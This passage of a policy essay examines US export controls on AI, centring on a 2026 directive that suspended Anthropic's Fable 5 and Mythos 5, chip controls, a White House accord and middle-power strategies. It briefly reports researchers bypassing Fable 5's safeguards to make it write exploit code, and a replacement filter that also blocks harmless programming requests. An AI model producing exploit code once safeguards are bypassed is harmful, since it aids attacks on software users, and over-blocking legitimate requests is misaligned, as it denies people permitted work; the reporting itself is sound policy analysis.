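Three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

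The letter claimed two legal powers. One allows the department to control new technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including weaker models of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back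 on sale. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason for the order, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities, but that account rests on a single source.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues (2026), reports that less than two weeks before the cutoff, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The cutoff also ended access for companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms, some in the middle of a task, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Britain lost access too, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

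Americans got access back first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

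Lifting the controls ended the licence requirement for both models. Mythos 5 stayed closed to the general public, as Anthropic had planned before the government stepped in. The restrictions on how new models are released have lasted longer. Anthropic promised to give the American government early access to its most capable models and to let officials test the safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, but that limit has since ended. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such reviews. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

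The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to stretch powers written for other purposes. According to Mondaq's analysis, treating access to a running model as an export is new. Foreign governments have no formal role in these decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its non-nuclear members a written right to peaceful nuclear technology, but a state that depends on an American model has only a contract with the company, which the American government can override.

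### Chip controls since 2022

The controls on chips are older and have a clearer target. In October 2022 the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and later extended them to other places from which chips might be diverted. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, describes a policy with two aims: for American companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) and for the controls to slow China down.

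In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would get preferential access to chips, countries under American arms embargoes would get almost none, and everyone else would face a cap on the computing power they could import. The tiers resembled the NPT's division of states, except that a country's tier depended mostly on its relations with Washington rather than on a cut-off date. Some allies in the middle tier complained. The framework also controlled exports of the trained parameters of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main duties took effect, and put nothing similar in its place.

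The remaining controls are narrower, and Washington can change them quickly. In 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings notes. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, so they bind firms in allied countries as well as Chinese buyers.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have learned to do more with less computation, that enforcement of the controls has gaps, and that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies that police it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but it spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and Washington had given up most of the controls by 2000. They also point out that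 a control can do real harm even while it is failing. Two years without the best chips could matter a good deal in a field that moves this fast.

The power-projection argument only partly fits the chip controls. China already has enough nuclear weapons to make an invasion unthinkable, so denying it chips does not keep the option of invading open. The controls preserve a US lead in AI, which would give the United States more freedom of action only if it brought the kind of military advantages that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

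### Conditions for partners, and China's own controls

Countries that want American technology may have to accept American terms. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The campus will still depend on American chips and much American expertise. Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower in this way can be the most rational choice for a country with serious security threats or little technical capacity of its own, but warns that the junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

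The last of Kroenig's five costs of proliferation is the loss of influence over allies. The Emirati deal has the opposite effect, because supplying frontier AI brings influence as long as few states can make it. Each new supplier would reduce that influence.

China could also restrict access to its models. It already controls some AI exports, and Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to rules it published in 2023 to decide which Chinese models may leave the country. This is a forecast, and no new ban is being reported. Several governments treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against an American cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski think this insurance could fail if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could withhold the next generation of models, though it could not take back copies people have already downloaded.

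### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular exchange on the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

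The accord at least concerns what the leaders do with their own technology, but it is voluntary and sets no caps. An auditor invited in by a company lacks the legal powers an inspector could use to stop a training run. The dialogue commits both governments to talk. Neither the accord nor the dialogue binds the leaders even as much as Article VI of the NPT does.

Other states have no part in either arrangement. Brazil and Japan can expect to learn what the companies' auditors find only if someone chooses to tell them, and the two superpowers can discuss an incident that affects Europe without European participation. Other states also lack a forum like the NPT review conferences where they could press the AI powers.

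The United States and China currently lack the shared interest in policing other states that drives Coe and Vaynman's model. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May 2026 that their negotiations had been mainly about chip controls for most of the previous year, and that the two sides meant different things by AI safety. The Chinese side was concerned mostly with present problems, such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. China was asking the United States to stop holding it back, which is a poor start for joint enforcement. The dialogue could matter more later if both came to fear what a third country or a criminal group might do with a powerful model. They might then agree more easily, and states excluded from the talks would have more reason to worry about the terms.

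### How states without frontier developers responded

Most governments have responded by funding their own AI, often calling it "sovereign AI". The table gives examples that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss.

| Place | Main effort | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Open-weight models and a very large campus | American chips and export terms |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned, mostly for data centres | American technology and rules |
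| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
| Britain | Twentyfold growth in public computing by 2030 | American frontier models |
| India | Models for Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
| Kenya | Data centres that run on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |

About 70 per cent of the national projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies may therefore come to rely on American chips. The projects are also small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 130 to 180.

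Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently, and that a country starting from little should not try. They recommend a cheaper form of independence, in which a government buys enough computing power to run an open-weight model for its ministries and essential services. This could cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The government, they say, should store the model's parameters itself and regularly practise switching to it, so that another withdrawal like the one in June would leave it with a worse model rather than none. Even this takes some hardware, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

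They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, much as they do for energy supplies. These would include published grounds for any restriction, advance notice and exemptions for allies. An American president could break such a promise, as Woodward and Rogoyski's own example of satellite navigation suggests. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Its European allies still paid for their own system, Galileo.

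Nobody knows how AI will develop, so Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider four scenarios in their Carnegie study of middle powers. They think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives the scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

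In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the leading models and the rest is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because the developers have learned to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States then has the motive and the means to keep the best systems to itself. Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the June directive as an early sign of this. They expect national security agencies to press for tighter limits as models gain military uses, and allied governments to lobby for a privileged tier of access. If the gap stays small, a cut-off would do much less harm, because a country that lost access to an American model could switch to an open one nearly as good.

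Their most general advice is to control something the frontier developers need. Such control would help in almost every scenario, and most in those that are worst for middle powers. The Netherlands has ASML, which leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of those chips. A country that can disrupt the leaders' supply chain has some protection against losing access itself. In Kroenig's terms, this lets a weak state constrain a strong one without any weapon.

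But few countries have an ASML, and a company's customers can look for other suppliers once the company becomes a threat. *Capability club* therefore proposes that the European Union, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others pool their research and computing power. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests smaller alliances that could threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted access. The threat would be believable only while open models remained close to the frontier, so in a Chokepoint World, where these countries would need it most, it would be weakest.

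In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June directive, Leicht (2026) doubts that hedging is enough if the frontier is decisive and the United States is unreliable. He argues that a country would then have to build its own frontier AI or accept being at the mercy of those who do, though he recognises that these premises may be wrong. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle and great powers will grow, but that the leaders will still depend on others for resources, which would limit how far they could dominate.

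This advice is mostly for middle powers. Uruguay has no lithography company and could not afford a large supercomputer, though it could join a regional pool or run a small open model. For the poorest states, Woodward and Rogoyski's simplest recommendation is probably the best. They think money spent on passwords, software updates and monitoring buys more protection today than money spent on training models, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have exploited ordinary weaknesses.

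### Security or commerce

Some people see these controls as protection against attack or a way to keep a military lead, while others see them as help for American companies. A government concerned mainly with security would restrict dangerous exports even when that cost its companies money, and would try to keep allied defenders supplied. One concerned mainly with business would keep foreign customers happy and act hardest against foreign competitors.

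The June directive was clearly bad for business, since it took one of the most advanced American products away from every customer for two and a half weeks. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that some countries may turn to Chinese AI. Commercial motives also don't easily explain the 2022 chip controls, which barred American companies from selling some of their best products in a very large market.

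Yet the government did not keep allied defenders supplied in June either. It published no criteria, made no exceptions for allies at first, and restored access to American organisations before foreign ones. Leicht argues that the administration was worried about cyber security at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available, without seriously considering allies. That fits the haste and lack of detail better than a plan to keep foreigners weak would. The Stimson Center raises another possibility, that officials can use safety measures as political leverage over the industry. This is hard to rule out because the letter is not public.

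Commercial interests explain other decisions better. The withdrawal of the diffusion framework and the reversal over the H20 both let American companies sell more abroad. The Saudi and Emirati deals serve both commercial and strategic purposes, because they bring in customers and investment while keeping those countries on American technology. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department released Fable 5 from the controls, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Leadership can mean military strength or market share, and Lutnick may have meant both.

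Commercial interests can shape security arguments. In the dispute over Chinese open-weight models, companies tended to favour the rule that suited their business, though each side may believe its security argument. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on these models, 179 founders and companies, many of them small, urged it to regulate dangerous uses instead of publication. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sell access to closed models, which free alternatives undercut, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model.

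On the commercial reading, a ban on Chinese models would protect closed-model companies in the United States and perhaps reduce some risk to American networks. It could hurt a dependent state that relied on an open Chinese model as its fallback, because American cloud companies might no longer be able to host the model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies partly for this reason.

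Security motives are mixed, as they were in the Gilpatric Committee's 1965 report. The June directive seems to have come mostly from fear of cyberattacks on the United States. Tech Policy Press reports a suspicion that Chinese users of American models might attack critical infrastructure, which is a fear of attack at home rather than of losing a military option abroad. The chip controls are closer to Kroenig's argument because they aim to preserve a lead over the one country that could take it away. Neither policy looks much like an attempt to keep small states from deterring an American invasion.

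Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home. If they are right, the controls may reduce small states' access in the short term without protecting anyone for long. Domestic regulation would bind the leading developers, and people in other countries would get some of the safety benefits without having to ask for them.

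Foreign customers have some protection in the meantime, because American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and lose money whenever Washington cuts off access. In June that commercial pressure may have helped to restore access, but it did not prevent the order, and the controls lasted eighteen days.
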